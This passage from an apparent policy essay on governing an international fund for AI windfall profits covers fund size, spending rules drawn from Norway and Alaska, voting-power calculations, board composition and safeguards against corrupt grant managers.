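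Better investment rules alone would probably not have saved Nauru's earlier trust. Some of its money went to public spending rather than bad investments, and the politicians who wanted to spend it could also have changed the rules. Norway's mandate works partly because the ministry, the bank and parliament each have some power to resist the others. When Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015, it gave donors such as Australia seats on the fund's oversight committee.

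### What changes when the fund is very large

Norway's fund owns an average of 1.5% of every listed company, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Shadow the Oil Fund*. A fund with the same mix of assets but nearly seven times as much money would own an average of 10%, and would reach Norway's ownership cap in many companies. Past that size, it would have to raise the cap, move into bonds and unlisted assets, or pay out more.

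An AI fund should not assume that it could invest trillions of dollars in unlisted assets. Norges Bank considers the size and long investment horizon of Norway's sovereign wealth fund well suited to property, but the fund's property investments have disappointed and make up only 1.6% of the fund, far below the 7% limit.

A very large fund also moves prices when it trades. Suppose an AI fund has $5 trillion, split 70/30 between shares and bonds, and share prices fall by 20%. Shares would then make up about 65% of the fund. To get back to 70%, the managers would have to sell about $210 billion of bonds and buy shares with the proceeds. Norway's mandate triggers rebalancing when the proportion of shares in its benchmark is more than two percentage points off at the end of a month. A public rule discourages panic, but other investors who know it can buy first and sell to the fund at a higher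 price. The AI fund could publish the trigger and spread its purchases over several months without announcing the dates.

Selling a large gift of AI shares has the same problem. If $5 billion of a company's shares traded each day and the fund sold no more than a tenth of that, it would need 200 trading days to sell $100 billion.

#### Political attention

The Norwegian ministry writes that for a fund as large as its own, "there is nowhere to hide". It worries that foreign governments may see the fund as an arm of Norwegian foreign policy. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Bache (2026), the head of Norges Bank, described a widening gap between what people in Norway and people abroad expect of responsible investors. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting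 ethics expectations at home and abroad*, so displeasing the United States could cost the fund money.

An international fund would have critics in every country, even though it would not represent any one country's foreign policy. Americans might object if a fund with Chinese board members owned 5% of Nvidia, and Chinese officials might object if it avoided Chinese companies. Buying government bonds instead of shares would not solve this, because selling a government's debt can raise its borrowing costs, and the government may see the sale as punishment.

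Managers who stay close to a published benchmark can defend their purchases by showing that they bought each company because it was in the index. Each exclusion and contested vote weakens that defence. A lower cap on stakes would also help, but a fund with the same asset mix as Norway's would reach a 5% cap in the average company at a little over three times the size of Norway's fund.

The founders could also divide the money among several funds with separate managers. Sweden did this with its pension reserves in 2001, partly so that no single public investor would dominate its stock market. It has recently merged some of those funds to save money. Each fund would be less conspicuous than a single large one, and one bad manager could do less damage. Governments would probably still treat the funds as a single owner if the same board appointed all the managers or told them how to vote their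 shares.

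## How much to pay out each year

The fund's spending rule sets how much it pays out each year. A rule that is too generous will shrink the fund's capital until little is left for later generations, but one that is too strict will leave people without help while the fund grows.

### Permanent or temporary?

A permanent fund pays out only what it can expect to earn above inflation. A spend-down fund pays out its capital as well and then closes. The Gates Foundation, for example, plans to close in 2045 after spending about $200 billion. The Fulcrum calls the ten-year plan for selling AI shares a "wasting trust", another name for a spend-down fund.

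The condition for permanence is:

yearly payout as a share of the fund ≤ expected long-run return above inflation, after costs

If a fund earns 3% a year above inflation and pays out 5%, its purchasing power falls by about 2% a year and halves in about 34 years. The 3% is the long-run compound return, which is lower than the simple average of yearly returns.

Even a fund that meets this condition may pay each person less over time. The UN expects the world's population to grow from about 8.3 billion now to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If the total payout only kept up with inflation, each person's share would fall by about a fifth in real terms.

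A spend-down fund that starts with *V*, earns *r* above inflation and closes after *N* years can pay the same real amount every year:

*P* = *V* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*N*)

For the $488 billion payment in the Windfall Clause's worked case, with a 3% return, this gives:

| The fund closes after | Yearly payout |
|---|---|
| 10 years | $57 billion |
| 20 years | $33 billion |
| 30 years | $25 billion |
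| Never | $15 billion |

So making the fund permanent costs the people alive in the next 20 years more than half of what they could have received.

### Three formulas in the same crash

A permanent fund still needs a formula for good and bad years. In these three, *V* is the fund's value at the start of a year and *P* is that year's payout, both adjusted for inflation:

- **Share of current value:** *P*ₜ = 3% × *V*ₜ
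- **Share of a five-year average:** *P*ₜ = 3% × (*V*ₜ + *V*ₜ₋₁ + *V*ₜ₋₂ + *V*ₜ₋₃ + *V*ₜ₋₄) / 5
- **Blend with last year's payout:** *P*ₜ = 80% × *P*ₜ₋₁ + 20% × 3% × *V*ₜ

Yale University has used a blend of this kind for its endowment.

Suppose a fund has been worth $100 billion for years and pays out $3 billion a year. A crash then cuts its value to $70 billion. After that it earns 3% a year above inflation, with no rebound.

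| | Share of current value | Five-year average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout before the crash | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Year 1 after the crash | $2.10 billion | $2.82 billion | $2.82 billion |
| Year 3 | $2.10 billion | $2.45 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Year 5 | $2.10 billion | $2.07 billion | $2.37 billion |
| Year 10 | $2.10 billion | $2.04 billion | $2.12 billion |
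| Fund's value after ten years | $70.0 billion | $68.1 billion | $66.5 billion |

Under the simple share, people lose 30% of their payment at once. The other two formulas cut it by 6% in the first year and spread the rest of the loss over several years. This gradual cut costs the fund 3% to 5% of its remaining capital, which seems worthwhile if families rely on the money for food. If markets recovered quickly, the smoother formulas would look even better, because most of the cut would never happen.

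A promise never to cut payments would be much more dangerous. If the fund kept paying $3 billion a year after this crash, it would be empty in about 41 years.

The five-year average needs one adjustment for an AI fund. If $488 billion arrived in a new fund, the formula would average it with four years of zeros and pay out only $2.9 billion in the first year, instead of $14.6 billion. The rule should therefore treat each new contribution as though the fund had held it for the full five years.

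### Norway's 3% guideline

Since 2001, Norway's guideline has allowed the government to spend, on average over time, the oil fund's expected return after inflation. According to the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the finance ministry put that return at 4% until the 2018 budget, when it lowered the figure to 3%.

Budgets have often departed from the guideline. The figures below for years up to 2016 come from Norges Bank's *Structural nonoil deficit as share of trend GDP for mainland Norway*. The later figures are the spending given in the Norwegian government's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026) divided by the fund's value at the start of each year.

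| Year | Guideline | Share of the fund spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4% | 6.5% |
| 2007 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 2009 | 4% | 4.2% |
| 2015 | 4% | 2.6% |
| 2020 | 3% | 3.6% |
| 2021 | 3% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 3% | 2.6% |
| 2026 | 3% | 2.7% |

These figures measure underlying spending, adjusted for effects such as that of a recession on tax revenue. The actual transfer can be quite different. In 2026 the government expects to transfer 466 billion kroner, compared with underlying spending of 579 billion.

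Spending exceeded the guideline by the most when the fund was young and share prices had recently fallen. It also exceeded the guideline after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, but came back down both times. In its 2022 budget, the Norwegian government planned to spend 84.4 billion kroner less than in 2021, after adjusting for inflation.

In ordinary years, Norway deliberately spends less than 3% of its fund. The finance ministry estimates that spending 2.7% in normal times will average about 3% in the long run, because bad years will need more. For 2027 the government has proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, again 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026).

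If a fund grows quickly, paying out a fixed percentage of it each year makes spending grow quickly too. Vargas (2025), in *Norway Selected Issues*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund, notes that underlying spending from Norway's fund was on course to reach about 13% of the economy outside oil in 2025, nearly three times the level of 2010. The fund now pays for more than a quarter of the government's budget, so a long fall in markets could force painful cuts. Vargas suggests adding a separate limit on the growth of public spending.

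An AI fund could have the same trouble in a boom, when people would get used to payments that the next crash would take away. It could limit increases in payments to, say, 5% a year above inflation and keep the rest as a reserve.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's Permanent Fund, the best-known public fund that pays individuals, invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. It was worth $91.9 billion in mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

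The original formula gave residents about half of the fund's average recent income. By 2016 oil prices had fallen and the state had a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

State Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, and in August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue in advance for a particular purpose, and the court found no exception for the dividend. Legislators therefore have to approve the money every year, as they do for any other programme, and the governor can veto it. The governor could therefore halve everyone's payment unless three-quarters of the legislature voted to override the veto.

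In 2018 Alaska's legislature adopted a percentage-of-value rule, which now lets the state withdraw 5% (5.25% until 2021) of the fund's average value over the first five of the last six fiscal years. In fiscal 2026 this came to $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. That was only 4.1% of the fund's value at the end of the year, because the average lags behind a rising market. The state can keep withdrawing at this rate indefinitely only if the fund earns about 5% a year above inflation in the long run, which is considerably more than Norway expects from its own fund.

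The new rule did not set how much of the withdrawal should go to residents, and the legislature left the old dividend formula in law but did not follow it. The 2025 dividends were $1,000 each and used less than a fifth of that year's withdrawal.

#### The dispute in 2026

Alaska's legislators can spend the Permanent Fund's earnings reserve but not its principal. About $4.0 billion left the reserve for the fiscal 2027 budget and dividend (Alaska News, *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year*, 2026). For the second year in a row, the state made no transfer to protect the principal from inflation (Alaska News, *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion*, 2026). If the reserve ran out, payments could stop even though the principal still held tens of billions of dollars.

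Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*, reports that Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000. This would be a poor deal for a resident who expected $1,000 a year forever, because that income is worth $20,000 at a 5% discount rate. But a resident who expected politicians to keep cutting the dividend might sensibly take the money.

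Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election, wants to amend the constitution's provision on the fund. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues that merging the two accounts would protect the government's revenue but not families, unless the amendment also guaranteed the dividend and limited state spending. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but the point about the accounts is sound, because a limit on the total withdrawal doesn't determine who gets the money.

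The founders of an AI fund should write into its founding document how much the fund pays out each year and what share of that goes to people rather than governments. They should also keep the money in one account, so that payments never depend on which part of the fund holds the cash.

### What the fund could pay each person

The world has about 8.3 billion people, and roughly 800 million of them live on less than $3 a day. The $488 billion payment would provide:

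| | Everyone | The poorest 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| All of it at once | $59 each | $610 each |
| Equal payments over 20 years | $3.95 a year each | $41 a year each |
| 3% a year for ever | $1.76 a year each | $18.30 a year each |
| Corpus needed to pay each person $1 a day for ever | $101 trillion | $9.7 trillion |

(The worked case uses 2010 dollars, so in today's money the payments in the first three rows would be roughly half as large again.)

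Paying everyone a dollar a day permanently would require a fund more than 40 times the size of Norway's, while paying only the poorest 800 million would require one a little over four times as large as Norway's. These sums are after costs, and sending someone $1.76 a year could easily cost more than that.

A dollar sent to a low-income country often buys at least twice what it would buy in the United States. The $3-a-day poverty line adjusts for this difference, so a payment of $1 a day might nearly double the income of someone living on $2.50 a day by the same measure.

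How long the windfall lasts matters at least as much as the size of any one payment. The table treats $488 billion as a single payment, but a company that stayed as profitable would owe a similar amount every year. A dollar a day for the poorest 800 million people costs $292 billion a year, so the fund could start paying it immediately and still save $196 billion a year. At a 3% return, those savings would reach $9.7 trillion after about 31 years, enough for the returns to fund the dollar a day even if the company collapsed.

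### Equal payments or the poorest first?

If the fund paid everyone equally, about nine-tenths of the money would go to people living on more than $3 a day. If, as before, we assume that an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, it would do 20 times as much good for someone living on $3 a day as for someone living on $60. This is a very strong case for paying the poorest first at any size the fund is likely to reach soon.

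One advantage of equal payments is that nobody has to prove that they are poor, which is hard for a farmer in Malawi with no payslip, and nobody loses the payment by earning more. Equal payments also fit the view that AI is a common inheritance. Cutting them takes the largest share of income from poor families. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, calculated that paying for a $342.6 million increase in Alaska's school funding out of the dividend would cost a household of four $2,200, whether it was rich or poor.

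People also defend equal payments by arguing that voters protect a benefit everyone receives. Alaska's experience only partly supports this. Its dividend has lasted more than 40 years, but since 2016 politicians have repeatedly paid less than the old formula would give. Recipients of an international fund could not vote out whoever cut their payments.

The fund could avoid most means tests by paying every adult in very poor places. The charity GiveDirectly has done this in rural Kenya, where it promised adults in some villages about $0.75 a day for twelve years. Some better-off villagers receive money too, and poor people elsewhere miss out, but the method is cheap to run and hard to manipulate.

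Paying the poorest first doesn't have to be permanent. The founders could commit to extending payments to more people once the fund can pay the poorest a dollar a day from its returns alone. Otherwise, people in middle-income countries might reasonably ask in what sense the fund belongs to them.

### Spending early or saving

The case for spending quickly rests on four premises:

1. AI will cause serious job losses soon.
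2. Help during those years does more good than the same help later.
3. People in later decades will be richer and need the money less.
4. The fund will have money in time and can get it to the people who need it.

Nobody knows whether large job losses will come soon, although some sceptics now think they are likely within a decade. If the losses do come, early help seems to do more good than later help. A family that sells its land or takes a daughter out of school after losing an income may never recover, even with a payment 20 years later.

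It is harder to be confident that later generations will be richer. AI could raise average incomes enormously, but the worry behind the fund is that the gains won't reach everyone. If they don't, the grandchildren of a garment worker in Bangladesh could need the money as much as she does.

Timing may be the biggest obstacle, because many people could lose their jobs before a Windfall Clause pays much. The fund would have little to spend early on unless it sold shares it had already received or governments lent it money against future payments.

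The case for saving also depends on several assumptions. One is that the windfall will end, perhaps because competitors drive prices down, while the need continues. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one future in which workers need help through a difficult transition, and another in which AI does nearly every job better than people can and many people become permanently unemployable. A fund that closed after ten years would suit the first future but fail badly in the second.

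Saving also makes sense only if the fund's returns exceed the growth in beneficiaries' incomes, as the discussion of trustees' duties explains, and if the fund survives. If there is a 1% chance each year that a government seizes the fund or its managers ruin it, an expected return of 3% is worth only about 2%. Over 50 years, the chance of losing everything would be about 40%.

Since the main disagreement is about whether the disruption will be temporary, the founders could divide the money. Suppose they put a quarter of the $488 billion into a pot to spend over ten years and paid out 3% of the rest each year. The fund would pay about $25 billion a year for ten years and $11 billion a year afterwards, compared with $15 billion every year if it paid out 3% of the whole amount. Payments would be over 70% higher in the first decade and 25% lower after that. This looks like a reasonable hedge,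 though a founder confident of rapid disruption would want a larger pot.

### Who may suspend the rule

Norway's parliament can depart from the guideline with an ordinary budget vote, and so far it has returned to the guideline after each crisis. But Norwegian politicians have to face voters who will live with the consequences. Members of an international fund's governing body would mostly answer to governments that want money now, so they need a stricter rule.

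Neither the managers nor the companies that pay in should be able to suspend the spending rule. The governing body should be able to do so, by a vote that depends on how far it wants to go:

| Decision | Vote needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower payments because the formula gives a lower figure | None | The formula itself |
| Spend up to one extra percentage point in an emergency | Simple majority, after independent economists confirm that published conditions are met | One year |
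| Spend more than that | Three-quarters | Two years, and never below the corpus's minimum value without the consent of the representative for future people |
| Pay less than the formula gives | Three-quarters | One year, and the fund owes the difference later |

The emergency conditions might include a sharp rise in extreme poverty or a large fall in employment across several regions. For the $488 billion fund, one extra percentage point would release about $4.9 billion. If the fund normally paid out slightly less than 3%, as Norway does, an occasional extra payout of this size would not threaten its permanence.

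Requiring a three-quarters vote lets a minority of just over a quarter block a larger response, even in a catastrophe. This is a serious drawback, but the emergency allowance reduces it, and a simple majority would make it too easy to empty the fund before an election. Underpaying should also require a three-quarters vote, because people who had planned around the money would suffer immediately, as Alaskans did in 2016.

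Every suspension should expire automatically, and a vote to renew it should need the same majority as the original vote. Members should vote only on the total payout. If they could also choose which countries received the extra money, each government would have a reason to declare an emergency at home.

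## Governing bodies, appointments and voting

An investment mandate or spending rule works only if someone other than the managers can enforce it. Large public funds therefore divide decisions among several bodies.

### Which body decides what

*Strategic Investment Funds*, a World Bank guide to state investment funds (Divakaran, Halland and colleagues, 2022), describes three levels: an owner who sets the objectives, a board that sets strategy and supervises, and managers who invest. It recommends that nobody serve at more than one level. Large funds usually also have an investment committee and a custodian, typically a bank, which holds the assets and releases them only on proper instructions.

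Here is how the bodies of an AI fund might handle a gift of $20 billion in one company's shares:

| Body | What it normally decides | Its part in selling the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | The purpose, the mandate, the overall risk and who sits on the board | Limits how much of the fund may be in one company |
| Board | Strategy, budget and the choice of chief executive | Sets a deadline for getting below the limit |
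| Investment committee | Large or unusual purchases and sales | Approves the plan of sale |
| Chief executive and staff | Daily investments | Sell the shares |
| Custodian | Nothing, but it checks each instruction | Hands over shares only against payment |

Malaysia's state fund 1MDB had a board and outside auditors, but its rules required the prime minister's written approval for major decisions. In 2009 the fund agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with an oil company, and its managers sent $700 million of that to an account controlled by a financier close to the prime minister. American investigators estimated the total theft at more than $4.5 billion. A custodian required to check every recipient against the board's decision might have stopped the $700 million payment.

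### How existing bodies count votes

If governments sit in the fund's assembly, they need a voting rule. Existing institutions use very different ones:

| Institution | What a decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | One vote per state, with a majority of those voting, or two-thirds on important questions | Half of the states voting, or just over a third |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | A majority of weighted votes, or 70% or 85% for some decisions | The United States alone, where the threshold is 85% |
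| Global Environment Facility | Consensus, or else 60% of member countries and 60% of contributions | Countries that make up over 40% of either total |
| Green Climate Fund | Consensus, or else four-fifths of the board members voting, with fewer than four opponents from either bloc | Four members from the same bloc |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | Two-thirds of each of two voting groups | Four of the ten members in either group |

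Giving each state one vote treats governments equally but gives people in less populous states more influence per person. The 97 least populous members of the UN could form a majority, although they contain less than 4% of the world's population.

Each IMF member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, the money it contributes (the IMF's own unit is worth roughly $1.40). Basic votes make up only about 5.5% of the total. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. A board of 25 directors, whom countries elect singly or in groups, makes most of the daily decisions. A director who represents a group must cast all its votes the same way, so a country that disagrees with its director can't vote separately.

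IMF voting weights also change slowly. Governments agreed in 2010 on a revision that took effect only in 2016. They agreed on another quota increase in 2023, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the board moved the deadline for members' consent to mid-November. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that even this increase would leave the American voting share and veto unchanged. An AI fund that weights votes should recalculate them automatically, say every five years.

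The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, protects donors and recipients by requiring a double majority, one counted by member countries and one by financial contributions. An AI fund should not copy the contribution requirement, because if one company had provided half of the money, it could block any decision.

The Green Climate Fund's board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing countries. The Global Fund's board also has two equal groups, but its donor group includes one seat for companies and one for private foundations, and its recipient group includes three for charities and affected communities. Both arrangements force the two sides to bargain but also make it easy to do nothing. Inaction is acceptable when members disagree about changing the AI wealth fund's purpose, but the yearly payout should continue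 under the existing formula if they can't agree on a new one.

### Why votes are not the same as power

Suppose four members have 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. By a common measure called the Banzhaf index, the member with 10 votes has as much power as the member with 25.

The index counts the winning coalitions in which a member is decisive, meaning that the coalition would lose if that member left. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), a paper on voting in the European Union, gives the formal definition. In this example:

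- The largest member can win with any one partner. It is decisive in three pairs and in three coalitions of three, or six coalitions in all.
- The other three members can win without it only if they all unite, since 25 + 20 + 10 = 55. Each of them is decisive in that coalition and in its own pair with the largest member, or two in all.

There are therefore 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 decisive positions. The largest member has half of them, and each of the others has a sixth.

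The result depends heavily on the number of votes a proposal needs, which voting theorists call the quota:

| Votes needed | Member with 45 | Member with 25 | Member with 20 | Member with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 60 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 85 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

If a decision needs 60 votes, the smallest member can never change the result. If it needs 85, any one of the three largest members can block it, so those three are equally powerful. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, calculated the index for all 188 IMF members at the time and found that their shares of power were quite sensitive to the threshold. The founders of an AI fund should therefore calculate the index for every threshold they plan to use before any government agrees to its voting weight.

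The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together. Members can also have influence that vote counts don't measure, such as by writing the agenda or paying for another member's army.

#### Weights by the square root of population

The mathematician Lionel Penrose used the same idea of decisiveness to work out how many votes each country should have. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) explains that the chance of one citizen's vote deciding a national election falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters. India has about 49 times as many people as Nepal, so an Indian voter is about one-seventh as likely to be decisive at home. India's delegate therefore needs about seven times the power of Nepal's for people in both countries to have equal influence over an international decision.

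These are approximate shares of the votes in a worldwide assembly under four rules:

| Rule | India | China | United States | Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| IMF votes | 2.6% | 6.1% | 16.5% | 0.06% |
| Population | 18% | 17% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Square root of population | 4.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

*Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) proposed giving each country in the EU's Council of Ministers a voting weight proportional to the square root of its population, with 62% of the total weight needed to pass a decision. Poland campaigned for the idea in 2007, but the other governments preferred a double majority, which now requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population.

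Penrose's argument assumes that citizens vote independently of each other, as if each tossed a coin. They probably wouldn't do so on whether their own country should get more money. If people within a country mostly agree, the case for weights closer to population is stronger. Many governments also don't hold free elections, so their citizens have no influence over how their delegate votes. Square-root weights are therefore easier to defend as a compromise than as a mathematical requirement of fairness. They are still a sensible compromise for an AI fund's assembly, because they recognise population without letting India and China together hold over a third of the votes.

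### What happens when politicians sit on boards

The same governments might also want seats on the board that supervises the investments. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) studied 2,662 investments that 29 sovereign wealth funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds that politicians helped manage made 45% of their investments at home, compared with 31% for the others. Funds that relied mainly on outside managers made 8% at home.

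Politicians' funds also tended to buy when prices were high. After adjusting for year and region, Bernstein and colleagues found that these funds chose industries with price-to-earnings ratios about four points higher than those of other funds' choices. Over the next year, the ratios fell by about four percentage points more than those of other funds' choices. This suggests that politicians' funds were more likely following trends than spotting good opportunities.

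However, only about seven of the 29 funds had politicians in management. The politicians may also not be the cause of the domestic investment, because a government that wants a fund to develop the domestic economy might both put ministers in charge and tell them to invest at home. Bernstein and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

American pension funds provide better evidence. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2019) examined 13,559 private equity investments that 212 public pension funds made from 1990 to 2011. Private equity funds buy companies or property that don't trade on a stock exchange. Each investment has a clear starting year, so the researchers could match it to the people on the board at the time. State laws had usually fixed the mix of board members decades earlier, so poor returns are unlikely to explain why some boards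 had more politicians. An earlier draft (Andonov and colleagues, 2016) found the same link between politicians on boards and poor returns among funds within a single state.

| An extra tenth of the board consists of | Change in yearly return on private equity, after fees |
|---|---|
| Officials whom another official appointed | −0.91 percentage points |
| Officials who sit there because of their office | −0.52 percentage points |
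| Members whom workers and pensioners elected | −0.2 to −0.4 percentage points |

The elected members did worse mainly because they had less financial experience, but that didn't explain the politicians' results. About half of the politicians' shortfall came from investments such as small funds with few other investors and projects in their own state. At a $10 billion pension fund, an extra $100,000 in finance industry donations to board members' campaigns was associated with a return 0.24 percentage points lower.

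Financial expertise does not prevent bribery. Paul Silvester, a state treasurer of Connecticut, had an MBA and had worked as an investment banker, but a court convicted him of taking bribes to direct pension money. The state's pension funds put $27.5 million into a private equity fund that returned eight cents on the dollar.

These losses affect only part of a portfolio. If a fifth of a fund is in private equity, a loss of 0.91 points there costs the whole fund about 0.18 points a year, or about $0.9 billion on the $488 billion payment in the Windfall Clause's worked case. A fund that mostly copies a published index would give politicians fewer chances to choose badly, so a strict investment mandate is probably as important as a well-chosen board.

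Later work on boards is less conclusive. The Center for Retirement Research's *Does Public Pension Board Composition Impact Returns?* scored the boards of 145 American pension funds on features such as size, membership and length of service. Each extra point was associated with a return 0.24 percentage points higher, according to Route Fifty's *It Matters Who Sits on Pension Boards and How Big They Are* (2019). But well-run states may have both better boards and better investments. The Reason Foundation, an American think tank, describes the research on board membership as mixed, but finds strong evidence that appointed officials make investment more political.

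### Keeping governments involved without putting ministers on the board

A board without politicians may invest better but lose the public's consent. If nine financiers lost $100 billion that belonged to humanity, governments that had never approved the risk might try to take over the fund.

Governments can keep the larger decisions and leave investing to others. India's government owns 49% of its National Investment and Infrastructure Fund, but Divakaran and colleagues list only two government representatives on the fund's eight-member board. Politicians may also be better at choosing board members than at serving on boards themselves. Rauh and his colleagues found that officials did better at selecting members of the public for pension boards than at investing, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

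In *US sovereign wealth fund could be a game-changer*, the Stanford researcher Ashby Monk recommends letting politicians make the appointments while a selection committee removes unsuitable candidates. An AI fund's committee could offer the assembly three names for each seat. The committee would then be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the fund, so no single government or donor should choose its members. For example, the heads of several national audit offices could appoint some members, and universities the rest.

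Appointments also need a timetable that no government can interrupt. Nigeria's sovereign wealth fund has a council that includes the president, all 36 state governors, academics and representatives of young people. This broad membership helped the fund win the states' support. But after the 2015 election the new president dissolved the boards of federal agencies, and the fund had no board for two years.

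Divakaran and colleagues suggest fewer than ten board members, with staggered terms and an independent chair. An AI fund could have nine members, each serving a single six-year term, and replace three every two years. A government that gained control of appointments would need two rounds, two years apart, to get a majority. Members should stay until their successors take office, so that nobody can empty the board by refusing to fill seats.

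### Should AI companies have seats?

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested including AI companies on the AI for Good Fund's oversight board because they could judge which uses of AI would work. Companies might also refuse to sign a Windfall Clause if they disliked the people who would spend their money.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models this second concern mathematically. Companies race to build a very powerful AI system and can go faster by being less careful. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every company with nothing. Under the Clause, the winner gives away a share of the prize, so losing the race is less bad and companies have less reason to take risks.

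The size of the effect depends on how the companies regard the fund. If the leader knows how far ahead it is, it chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead × (1 − *g* × *d*) / (*e* × (1 − *g*))

Here *g* is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, *e* is how much a company dislikes a rival's victory, and *d* is how much it dislikes the way the fund spends the money. Both *e* and *d* range from 0 to 1, where 1 means "as bad as a disaster".

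Suppose there are two companies, the leader is ahead by 0.2, *e* is 0.8 and the winner gives away half. Neither company knows yet which of them will lead. The model then gives:

| | No Clause | Clause with a fund they like (*d* = 0.2) | Clause with a fund they distrust (*d* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 25% | 45% | 32.5% |
| Average value to each company | 0.150 | 0.315 | 0.146 |

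Both companies gain a lot by signing if they like the fund. If they distrust it, each would refuse because signing would leave it slightly worse off, even though signing would still make the world safer.

The model's numbers are invented, and real companies may not calculate this way. The model also measures only what companies think of the fund, so a fund that spent everything on those companies' customers might score very well. Still, it gives founders a good reason to agree on the fund's purposes with companies before the companies sign.

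The case for giving companies votes afterwards is weaker. A company with a board seat could learn when the fund planned to sell its shares, or argue against being sued for a missed payment. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has long reserved two of its 28 board seats for vaccine makers, who must stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. At an AI fund, companies would have such conflicts in most of the important decisions. They could instead have an advisory panel that comments on AI projects but sees no information about investments or claims for money.

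### Elected members and members chosen by lot

If only governments vote, no voting rule can protect people from interests that governments share. For example, the assembly might consider giving national treasuries a tenth of the money meant for the poorest people. Nearly every government would gain, so the proposal could pass under any of the rules above. Stopping it would require members who don't represent governments.

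A worldwide election would give such members the clearest mandate, but there is no world electoral roll, some governments would control the result in their countries, and voters would know little about the candidates. The pension evidence suggests that elected members would need financial training if they sat on the board, but less of it in an assembly that does not choose investments.

A lottery is more practical. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people to discuss climate change before a UN summit. They drew locations at random, favouring densely populated areas, and local groups then found candidates there for a final draw. A group of 100 chosen in proportion to population would include about 18 people from India, four from the United States and ten from among the world's poorest 800 million. The chance of including anyone from Tuvalu would be about one in 8,000,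 so small countries would still need their governments' seats.

Nobody can bribe or threaten members chosen by lot until the draw reveals who they are. Afterwards they are vulnerable, especially if they live under a government that wants a particular result, so they should vote in secret and serve only once. They would also depend on staff to explain the finances.

Given these limits, a citizens' panel chosen by lot is better suited to a narrow role. The assembly could be required to get the panel's consent before changing the fund's purpose or moving money from people to governments. The Global Fund already requires the consent of two groups, which in this fund would be governments and citizens. Asking the panel to choose investments would be much harder to justify.

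### Testing the grant fund's safeguards on a corrupt chair

O'Keefe and colleagues list seven safeguards for their expert grant-making body, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund. Suppose the fund's chair secretly works for her home government and wants to send $2 billion to a construction company owned by the family of that country's president.

| Safeguard | How the chair might get round it | A repair |
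|---|---|---|
| Several managers, or a majority, approve each grant | She recruits allies or controls what the others read | Require a majority, and let any manager order an outside review |
| Other managers can veto a suspicious grant | She vetoes honest grants until colleagues support hers | Let a veto delay a grant, not kill it |
| Managers come from and live in different countries | She pays colleagues from abroad | Check every manager's finances each year |
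| Nobody approves grants that mainly benefit their own or their host country | She sends the money to a neighbour that hires the company | Apply the ban to contractors and their owners |
| Managers vote anonymously | Her allies hide behind the secrecy | Keep a sealed record that investigators can open |
| Caps limit each grant and each country's total | She splits the grant, or declares an emergency | Add up related grants, and let only the assembly waive the cap |
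| A procedure exists for removing corrupt managers | She keeps it off the agenda | Let any three managers call a meeting without her |

Requiring more approvals makes corrupt grants much less likely if managers are corrupt independently of each other. If each of nine managers has a 5% chance of being corrupt, there is a 7% chance that at least two are, which is enough to pass a grant that needs two approvals. The chance that at least five are corrupt, a majority, is about one in 30,000. But if the chair helps choose the other managers, they are no longer independent, and the one-in-30,000 estimate is of little use. The chair should therefore have no part in appointments.

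Even if every other safeguard fails, the cap limits how much the chair can divert to projects in any one country. If the fund pays out 3% of $488 billion a year and no country may receive more than 5% of that, the limit is about $730 million a year. The chair would try to get around it through the proposal's exception for urgent grants, which would let a supermajority of the other managers waive the cap.

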